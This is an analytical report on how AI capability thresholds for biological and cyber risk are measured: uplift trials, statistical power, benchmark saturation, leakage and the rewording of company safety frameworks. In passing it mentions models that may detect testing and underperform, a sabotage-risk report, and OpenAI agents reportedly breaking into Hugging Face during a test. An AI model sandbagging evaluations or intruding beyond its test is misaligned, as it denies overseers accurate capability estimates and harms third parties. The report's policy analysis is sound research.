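By early 2025, models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could use that knowledge to do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial that summer.

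An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the second could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. They then worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance.

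That outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) did so, a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. With so few successes, the ratio is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are about equally compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

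The other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. That gap was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, although leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

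Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model, which combined the results from all five tasks to get a steadier estimate. The estimated uplift in success on a typical task was 1.42 times, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% chance that AI helped at all. For completing the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

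"No significant difference" is therefore a poor summary for a regulator. If a law set its threshold at a doubling, this trial would not show whether the models had crossed it, because both intervals include 2. If the threshold were a tripling, the trial would be fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models were below it. Even then, the researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since better tools and more practised users could get more from the same models.

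How long this finding will hold depends on why the benefit was so small. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a technique teaches things that text cannot. If manual skill was the main obstacle, more knowledgeable models might not change much. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They report that models from 2026 are more accurate, which makes a larger uplift plausible today, although only another trial with people in a laboratory could confirm it.

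### Where other studies agree and conflict

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with tasks done at a computer. Novices worked on problems from eight test sets relevant to biological security, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four test sets that the experts had taken.

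The bottom of that interval is almost exactly the top of Hong's. The studies don't contradict each other, because this one counted correct answers and Hong's counted finished laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The larger number should also be treated with some care. Only 57 people took part, ten of whom did all the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Participants knew when they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the questions online.

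The studies found that novices use these models badly. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. In the computer-based study, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A test of "uplift to novices" could therefore show less capability than a direct test of the model, and its result could rise as people learn to use AI, even if the model doesn't change.

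Smaller trials have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists earlier studies with human participants. An Anthropic study of 30 experts in 2024 found no significant uplift, and an Anthropic laboratory study of eight people in 2025 found no evidence of uplift. The results of a ten-person laboratory pilot leaned in favour of AI, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

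The same list gives Claude Opus 4 an uplift of 2.53 times, while Anterola and colleagues give it 1.82. The two figures probably come from different trials. Zhang and colleagues say Anthropic's novice trials of its Claude 4 models were about acquiring biological weapons, whereas the 1.82 comes from an expert trial that scored written protocols. If the threshold were a doubling, Opus 4 would exceed it only on the first figure. An uplift figure means very little unless readers also know the task, the participants and the scoring method.

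### How many people a trial needs

Small trials are so common because large ones are expensive, and the number of people required can be surprisingly high. Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of finding an effect when none exists, and at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for. With those conventions, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

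n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 comes from the two conventions. The terms in square brackets measure how much results vary by chance within each group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

| Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Difference | Ratio | People in each group |
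|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 | About 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2 | About 430 |
| 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4 | About 70 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 | About 80 |
| 50% | 55% | 5 points | 1.1 | About 1,560 |

A trial to detect a rise from 5% to 10% would need more than 860 people in total, over five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. If each person attended 39 four-hour sessions, the trial would take about 134,000 hours of laboratory time.

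Hong and colleagues expected about 75 people in each group to be enough, based on predicted success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing an easier task, on which more people succeed, but results on an easier task are weaker evidence about whether anyone could make a weapon.

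Time is the other constraint. The laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025 and the results appeared on 18 February 2026. The models available to the AI group changed during the trial, with GPT-5 added partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. Anthropic then released Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February. A developer that releases a new model every two or three months can't run and analyse an eight-week trial of each one before deciding whether to release it, unless it accepts long delays.

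### Ruling a threshold out

Developers therefore rely mainly on faster, less direct evidence. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual methods. A developer can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it already considers safe, which takes days. It can also spend a few days to a couple of weeks on proxy tests, which measure a skill needed for a step that experts believe stops most would-be attackers. The report describes full trials as too demanding to run on every model, and suggests using them occasionally to estimate the danger from AI models in general.

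The quick methods show that a model is below the threshold by testing for an ability it would need to reach it. Suppose experts agree that a model could not give a novice meaningful help with a weapon unless it could solve certain laboratory problems about as well as a specialist. If the model scores far below specialists on those problems, the developer can conclude that it is below the threshold without measuring uplift. This is a sensible way to save effort on weak models.

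The conclusion depends on the experts having picked the right bottleneck. A model might fail the chosen test but still help an attacker in a way nobody tested. The conclusion also depends on the developer having brought out the model's full ability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a version with fewer safety restrictions, since an attacker may find a way around them. It also recommends leaving a margin, because people often discover better ways of using a model after its release. Attackers could also combine two models that each fail the test alone.

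A high score does not show that a model has reached the threshold, since Hong's trial found no clear benefit from models that had beaten specialists on written tests. So over a wide range of scores, the proxy test can neither clear a model nor show that it has reached the threshold. Leading models are already in that range for biology. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for experts, and that models have nearly reached the ceiling on a set of written questions about biological threats.

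When developers cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, they rely on expert judgement. They ask specialists to probe the model, run small trials and consider whether the results add up to meaningful help. Anthropic's expert trials left much to judgement. The measured uplift was 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, just below the 2 times that the company had set in advance as a signal. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that these are small samples without confidence intervals, so the rise and the dip could both be noise. A newer model might also detect that it is being tested and underperform as a result.

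Because that band is wide, it matters a great deal which default a regulator chooses. If duties apply unless a developer can rule the threshold out, they cover every model in the band, but if they apply only after somebody shows meaningful uplift, they cover none. Companies have sometimes taken the first approach voluntarily, as when OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its biological threshold without "definitive evidence" that it had.

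### From uplift to expected harm

The harm a model would cause depends on uplift, how many people try to cause harm, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. Other industries set limits on the risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. They recommend that companies and regulators first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on that threshold.

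Anterola and colleagues follow this advice for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each type of attack, they calculate:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They do this once with AI and once without it, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences across all types of attack. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain fraud, each success costs the victim $1 million, and AI raises the success rate from 5% to 10%. Expected harm rises from $50 million to $100 million. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, expected harm rises to $200 million, so an uplift trial that measured only the success rate would miss two thirds of the increase.

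The calculation then adjusts for how people can access the model. Anterola and colleagues assign a value of 1 to a model the public can use through a company's servers, a lower value to one limited to approved customers, and possibly a higher value to one that anyone can download and modify.

They could fill in this formula for cyberattacks because cybercrime is common and leaves records. They start with an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, within a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They measure capability with a simulation of a complete 32-step attack on a company network. Earlier models never finished it, but GPT-5.5 did in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Under their assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos would add about $68 billion a year in harm. To bring that below $1 billion, the figure they borrow from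 California's SB 53, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

These amounts are only illustrative, because many of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions and the calculation leaves out the benefits of AI that helps defenders. Their figure is also an annual total made up largely of small crimes, while the SB 53 figure refers to a single incident. So the researchers don't base their proposed floor, the minimum threshold for all companies, on the dollar amount. A model would cross the lowest floor if it could complete the simulated attack at all, with a fixed computing budget and harness.

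A single completion is enough to cross the threshold, even though the test is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. The test requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, but with the chosen method this happens whenever there is at least one success. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A rule that required, say, three completions in 20 attempts would be less sensitive to luck.

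Anterola and colleagues have no comparable data for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against. There is also no single biological test that covers a whole attack, still separates the best models and is accepted across the field.

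An attack has several stages, from planning to release, and the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Existing tests mostly measure the early stages, which depend on information, while the later ones depend more on physical skill and equipment. If a hypothetical attacker has a 40% chance of planning correctly and a 0.5% chance of completing everything else, the overall chance is 0.2%. A model that doubles the chance of planning correctly also doubles the overall chance, to 0.4%, but this is an increase of only 0.2 percentage points.

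The future biological floor they outline might apply once the 90th percentile of many simulated estimates of overall uplift is above 2, so a doubling in only about a tenth of the simulations would be enough. They would count the uplift only if it came mainly from the later, practical stages, because they argue that gains in planning don't change the chance of success. Their formula doesn't quite support this, since it multiplies the chances of success at each stage, and doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance. A better reason to focus on the later stages is that early ones may have less room to improve. A stage that attackers already pass 80% of the time can improve by at most a quarter, while one they pass 1% of the time could improve many times over. Applying such a floor would require estimates of how much AI helps at each practical stage, which nobody has yet produced.

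## How long does a benchmark score keep its meaning?

Benchmarks are much quicker to run than uplift trials, but a score that marked an exceptional model when lawmakers chose it may mean much less a year or two later. The best models may reach the top of the scale (saturation), or test questions may leak into training data. Some questions may be faulty. Models may also get better at the test without improving much at the ability it is meant to measure.

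*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models how a test becomes less useful over time. A question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, and it becomes less useful as models or their developers become familiar with it. Statisticians often measure a question's usefulness as p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that a model answers it correctly. This gives 0.25 for a question that strong models get right half the time and about 0.01 for one they get right 99% of the time. A test made only of the easier questions would therefore need about 25 times as many questions as a test made only of the harder ones to separate two strong models equally well.

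### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024, when older tests no longer separated the best models. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. To write them, professors and postdoctoral researchers spent weeks on small research projects and turned each result into a question whose answer a computer could check. The best model scored about 5%, and Epoch's website suggested that some of the problems might resist AI for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

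Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro then raised the record to 13%. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. Epoch corrected the problems in June, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Some of the jump from 38% to 88% may come from the corrections, since a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong.

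Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. This standard counts a success by any model on any attempt, so no single model has to solve every problem in one run. Epoch bases its scores on the 41 problems it keeps private, out of 43 in the corrected version, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers and the only higher score is 100%. A single problem can also decide whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 87.8%, while 量子位 gives it 90.2%. The difference is one problem, but a law with a 90% threshold would cover the model only under the second figure.

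### Faulty and leaked questions

Epoch AI began correcting FrontierMath after OpenAI found more errors in it than OpenAI had expected. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, then had mathematicians review them. It corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the original version, and a law written in July 2025 with a 70% threshold might never have applied to anyone.

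OpenAI found both faulty questions and leakage in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. Each problem comes with automatic checks that decide whether a model's code works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describe the audit, which OpenAI published on 23 February 2026. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had checks that rejected correct solutions.

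OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original programmers' solution may pass a faulty check that an equally good new solution fails, so a very high score could be better evidence of memory than of skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch rated it "Flawed" in September.

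Leakage is hard to measure from a rising score alone. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute saturation both to better models and to the likely presence of test questions in training data. New questions about events after a model's training can help separate the two causes. OpenAI took this approach with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original test but 39% on a version built from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Astra's training knowledge ends in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so its training data is unlikely to include the newer vulnerabilities. But those vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

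### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even a private test with no errors can become a worse guide to real ability. Tier 4 checks only the final answer, so a lucky shortcut scores the same as a full argument. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

When Epoch launched Tier 4, a near-perfect score would have seemed a strong sign that a model could do original research. In September 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested this ability more directly with 68 unsolved mathematical problems. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Astra solved two, with a budget of $300 per problem. The new test is much harder, so this result doesn't make the Tier 4 score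 meaningless, but lawmakers who had used 90% on Tier 4 to mean "can do research mathematics" would have overestimated the model.

This is the most serious problem for a trigger, because lawmakers choose a benchmark for the ability it is meant to measure. Better answer keys don't solve it. Broader measures also have an uncertain link to real-world effects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* leaves open how far a gain on Epoch's Capabilities Index translates into real-world impact. The index tracked METR's measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete, but that measure also comes from tests and has since saturated.

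### The Joint Research Centre's six tests today

Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a test once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. They would still keep GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, under this rule. The top scores in OpenAI's September table are 96.0% for Astra, 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May.

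Hobbhahn and colleagues would let a regulator lower the ceiling to allow for mislabelled questions. That would not help here, because the ceiling can't be lower than Astra's 96.0%, and Sol would still be 1.4 points below that. The rule measures how close models are to a perfect score, but a regulator needs to know whether the test can still distinguish between them.

The company Vals AI shows how a more practical rule might work. It stopped running MATH 500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, because performance had saturated. Vals AI's *MATH 500* lists the three best scores in January 2026 as 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%. All three are more than three points below 100%, so the test would have stayed in use under the Joint Research Centre rule. But random error on 500 questions is typically about 0.9 points at that level, more than twice the gap between first and third place.

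OpenAI's table leaves out the study's other five tests, so it can't show whether they pass the saturation rule. The study also judges tests by whether companies use them to compare their best models, and the absence of these five suggests they are doing worse on that criterion. HumanEval and MATH-level-5 are the most likely to have failed the saturation rule since the study, because their best scores in the study's February 2025 table were already 97.0% and 95.2%, compared with 81.3% for MMLU-Pro. The study reports no scores for SWE-bench Verified or MLE-bench. About 8 of the 50 problems in the study's short version of SWE-bench Verified would have faulty checks if the errors OpenAI found were spread evenly.

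### What a saturated trigger can still do

A saturated benchmark can still be a useful trigger, because applying a law with a fixed threshold only requires knowing which side of it a model is on. The invented example below uses a law that covers any model scoring at least 60%. "Ability" is the model's true ability, which the regulator cannot see.

| Model | Ability | Test score | Does the law cover it? |
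|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2025 | 40 | 30% | No |
| Best model of 2026 | 60 | 75% | Yes |
| Best model of 2027 | 80 | 98% | Yes |
| Best model of 2028 | 100 | 98% | Yes |
| Cheap model of 2028 | 60 | 75% | Yes |

The test saturates in 2027, but the law still classifies every model correctly. However, the government can no longer use the test to set a higher threshold that would place stricter duties on the best model of 2028 than on the best model of 2027, because both score 98%.

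The law also comes to cover ordinary models, such as the cheap one from 2028. US export limits on supercomputers had this problem as ordinary computers got faster. It can happen quickly in AI too. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, scores higher on GPQA-diamond than the 93.7% listed for Claude Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table. Whether this is a flaw depends on the law's purpose. If the best model of 2026 could help someone attack a power grid, a cheap model with the same ability may be more worrying, because more people can use it. But if the law was meant to supervise a handful of leading companies, it now covers too many.

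A model can pass a threshold without the ability it represents if the test has leaked, and a corrected answer key can move an unchanged model across the threshold. A law therefore has to name the exact version of the test. It also helps to set the threshold well below the test's ceiling. A threshold of 95% on GPQA-diamond would cover Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash but not GPT-5.6 Sol, although all three scores are within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

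### Ways to make a score last longer

Epoch AI's benchmarking team thinks people worry too much about saturation, and argues in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that AI can speed up the creation of new tests. Esposito and Zhang are less optimistic. They assume that the cost of a useful question rises faster and faster as models improve, because fewer experts can write one. They also expect private companies to spend too little on good tests, since much of the benefit goes to others, and recommend public funding.

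Recent tests support the concern about cost. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking work, argues that new reasoning tests must give up at least one familiar feature: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading or experts who can still beat the models. He accepts that this takes more time and money. FrontierMath Erdős keeps the easy grading, but its full budget is $20,400 per model, far above the $1,000 limit that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested. Without easy grading, two examiners could give the same model different scores, which would be a different problem for a score trigger.

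Hidden questions are a good defence against leakage. They also let the test's owner check for it by comparing a model's scores on questions its developer has seen and questions it has not. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI had not seen. Leakage would normally produce the opposite pattern. But the groups are small and the difference was not statistically significant, so the check could have missed a modest amount of leakage.

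When a test is secret, fewer people can find its mistakes. The Tier 4 errors lasted almost a year, and the company that noticed how common they were had privileged access. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing, checking and replacing them. That protects the test better than full publication, but developers could no longer run it themselves to find out whether the law applies to them.

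Combined indices such as Epoch's are much harder to saturate than a single benchmark, but Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its method inherits most of the limitations of the tests it combines. A combined score can also hide differences in the ability that a law is meant to cover. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra scores 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On the software engineering index, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A threshold of 165 would therefore cover only Astra on the general index and only Fable 5.1 on the software engineering index. A law about cyberattacks would probably need the narrower measure.

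### If the tests change every six months

The six-monthly review that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose may be about right for a benchmark like Tier 4, where the best score rose from 31% in January 2026 to 88% in June. A longer schedule is difficult to set in advance because even test writers misjudge how long their tests will last. When GPT-5.4 Pro still held the record, Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that the FrontierMath team expected saturation "in the next year or two", but Tier 4 was saturated by September.

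When the tests change, old and new scores can't be compared directly, but the ranking of the models is more stable. Hobbhahn and colleagues removed some of their four tests and ranked the 33 models again. Their figures imply that removing one test reversed the order of 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs of models, and removing two reversed 31 to 53. Replacing old tests with harder ones might change the ranking more, since the new tests may require different skills.

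A regulator could keep the legal threshold at the same level of ability by retesting the reference model at each review. If the reference model scores 60% on the old tests and 25% on the new ones, the threshold moves from 60% to 25% but still represents roughly the same ability. The regulator would need a stored copy of the reference model, because companies eventually withdraw old ones. The method also fails if the new test is too hard, because a reference model that scores zero can't provide a useful threshold. FrontierMath Erdős is already so hard that Astra scored only 3%.

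The regulator could bridge that gap with a series of models that each do reasonably well on both an old test and a newer one, which is roughly how a combined index connects its tests. But each connection adds some error. If the test changed every six months and each change added a random error of about one index point, the line would typically be off by two points after two years, as much as the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index. If the errors all went in the same direction, it would be off by four.

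The reason for choosing the threshold is harder to preserve. Lawmakers might have picked a score because experts thought models at that level could help someone write malicious software. After four changes, the index might depend mostly on office work and long mathematical proofs. Officials could still calculate which models are above the old threshold, but they would need new evidence that it is related to malicious software.

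### When the line moves with the best models

The regulator could instead raise the threshold as the best models improve, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition to identify the systems that independent auditors should examine. It defines frontier AI as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Such a threshold keeps up with the leading models as long as the tests can still compare them.

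But it tracks danger poorly. Suppose the best model scores 150 on some index in 2026, the record rises by 15 points a year, and models become dangerous at a fixed score of 150.

| Year | Best model | Line one year behind | Model at 140 | Model at 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 150 | 135 | Above the line, not dangerous | Does not exist yet |
| 2027 | 165 | 150 | Below the line, not dangerous | Above the line, dangerous |
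| 2028 | 180 | 165 | Below the line, not dangerous | Below the line, dangerous |

In 2026, the moving threshold covers a harmless model, and by 2028 it no longer covers a dangerous one, so that model's regulatory duties end. A fixed threshold of 150 would have classified both models correctly throughout.

The best argument for a moving line is that the dangerous level may rise too. Defenders can use new models to find and repair weak software, so an attack that worked in 2026 may fail in 2028. But defences won't necessarily improve as fast as the best models, and they may improve much more slowly against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A moving line would free older models from regulation on schedule even if defences hadn't improved.

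A threshold that moves with the state of the art also makes a company's duties depend on its rivals. One company could lose its duties because another released a better model, and the law would have to specify whether unreleased models count towards the state of the art. A fixed threshold avoids both problems, and a government could still raise it given evidence that defences have improved.

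## How long does a real-world threshold keep its meaning?

Models can't saturate a real-world threshold the way they saturate a benchmark. A novice with a biological weapon would be as dangerous in 2028 as in 2023, whatever models score on tests by then. But a threshold's meaning can still change if someone rewords it, reads the same words differently or compares the model with something new. The longest record of such changes is in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The wording of these frameworks also matters outside the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

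### What the companies kept, reworded and dropped

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them in 2026. The policy ties capability levels to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the first version, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm, compared with search engines and textbooks. That wording covered every kind of misuse but didn't describe the person misusing the model.

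A year later, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the novice. It set the threshold at significant help for people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" in making or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and using them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, describes the novice in the same words. By then, Anthropic had dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the threshold and added that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

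| Threshold | Earlier wording | Latest wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, novices | 2023: substantially higher risk of deliberate catastrophe | July 2026: significant help with chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds | Rewritten in 2024; the description of the novice has stayed since |
| Anthropic, expert teams | March 2025: substantial uplift to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | July 2026: a model that can replace world-leading weapons specialists | Rewritten in February and May 2026 |
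| Anthropic, automated AI research | October 2024: automating an entry-level researcher, or dramatic acceleration | July 2026: replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers, or dramatic acceleration | Entry-level clause dropped in 2026; acceleration redefined several times |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | 2023: an example of catastrophic misuse | None | Put under "ongoing assessment" in 2024; dropped in February 2026 |
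| OpenAI, cyberattacks | April 2025: "High" and "Critical" levels of automated attack | Same text in a July 2026 comparison | No change found in that period |
| OpenAI, persuasion | 2023: content that could move almost anyone to act | None | Dropped in April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | September 2025: uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Same text in a July 2026 comparison | No change found in that period |

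In the July 2026 comparison, Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic has no cyber threshold. They say the company postponed a decision in version 2.2 of its policy, then dropped the category in version 3.0 without making one. Anthropic's documents support this, although the postponement began in October 2024, seven months before version 2.2. Anterola and colleagues also join two separate parts of the policy in a passage they present as a verbatim quotation.

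Their account starts too late to include the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covered cyberattacks under its general wording about catastrophic misuse. In 2024, Anthropic said that it did not yet know where to set a threshold for cyberattacks, and that the same abilities might help defenders. The table of thresholds in version 3.0 (2026) has no entry for cyberattacks, so the policy had no cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview to cross when it completed a simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic may still have commitments on cyberattacks elsewhere, because it deals with some legal requirements in separate documents, and SB 53 counts certain cyberattacks as catastrophic risks.

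OpenAI has revised its thresholds less often. It published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the new framework's list no longer included mass manipulation. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and argued that OpenAI still had a responsibility, even if society also needed to respond.

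A company can drop a risk that regulators still want it to assess. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists harmful manipulation and cyberattacks among four risks that a developer must always assess.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, after its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. It is unclear whether new wording has replaced the 2025 thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the framework's "Critical" level to classify GPT-6 Astra.

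Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on expected harm, so the capability needed to reach it could change without any rewording. If banks and power companies repaired their software faster, the same model might fall below the threshold. OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, so they depend less on the state of the world. But they refer to "reasonably hardened targets", and a reasonable defence in 2028 may be much stronger than one in 2025.

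### Decisions without a clear test result

By 2025, the best models scored too well on biology tests for those tests to rule out danger. Companies still used the wording of the thresholds to make decisions, mostly to determine what they had to disprove. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was well below it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for novices.

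OpenAI made a similar choice about cyberattacks. Its "High" level covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes that coding model as the first the company treated as High for cyber risk, again as a precaution. The release later drew a complaint about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

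The "Critical" level is much more demanding. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), about seven months after it first used the High level.

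The available scores measured only part of what this wording describes. For example, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench by turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but the first part of the Critical definition concerns vulnerabilities that nobody has reported yet. Someone who had only the score would still have to judge whether Astra could find new ones.

Anthropic found its wording about automated research harder to apply. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to prepare a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but added that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk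 of sabotage by the model, rather than relying on those assessments alone.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy and dropped the entry-level researcher threshold. A new threshold for AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage served part of the same purpose. The company could therefore keep examining the risk without having to decide whether a model could do a junior researcher's job.

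The wording probably had the most influence on a finding about expert teams. In the February 2026 version, a model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19.

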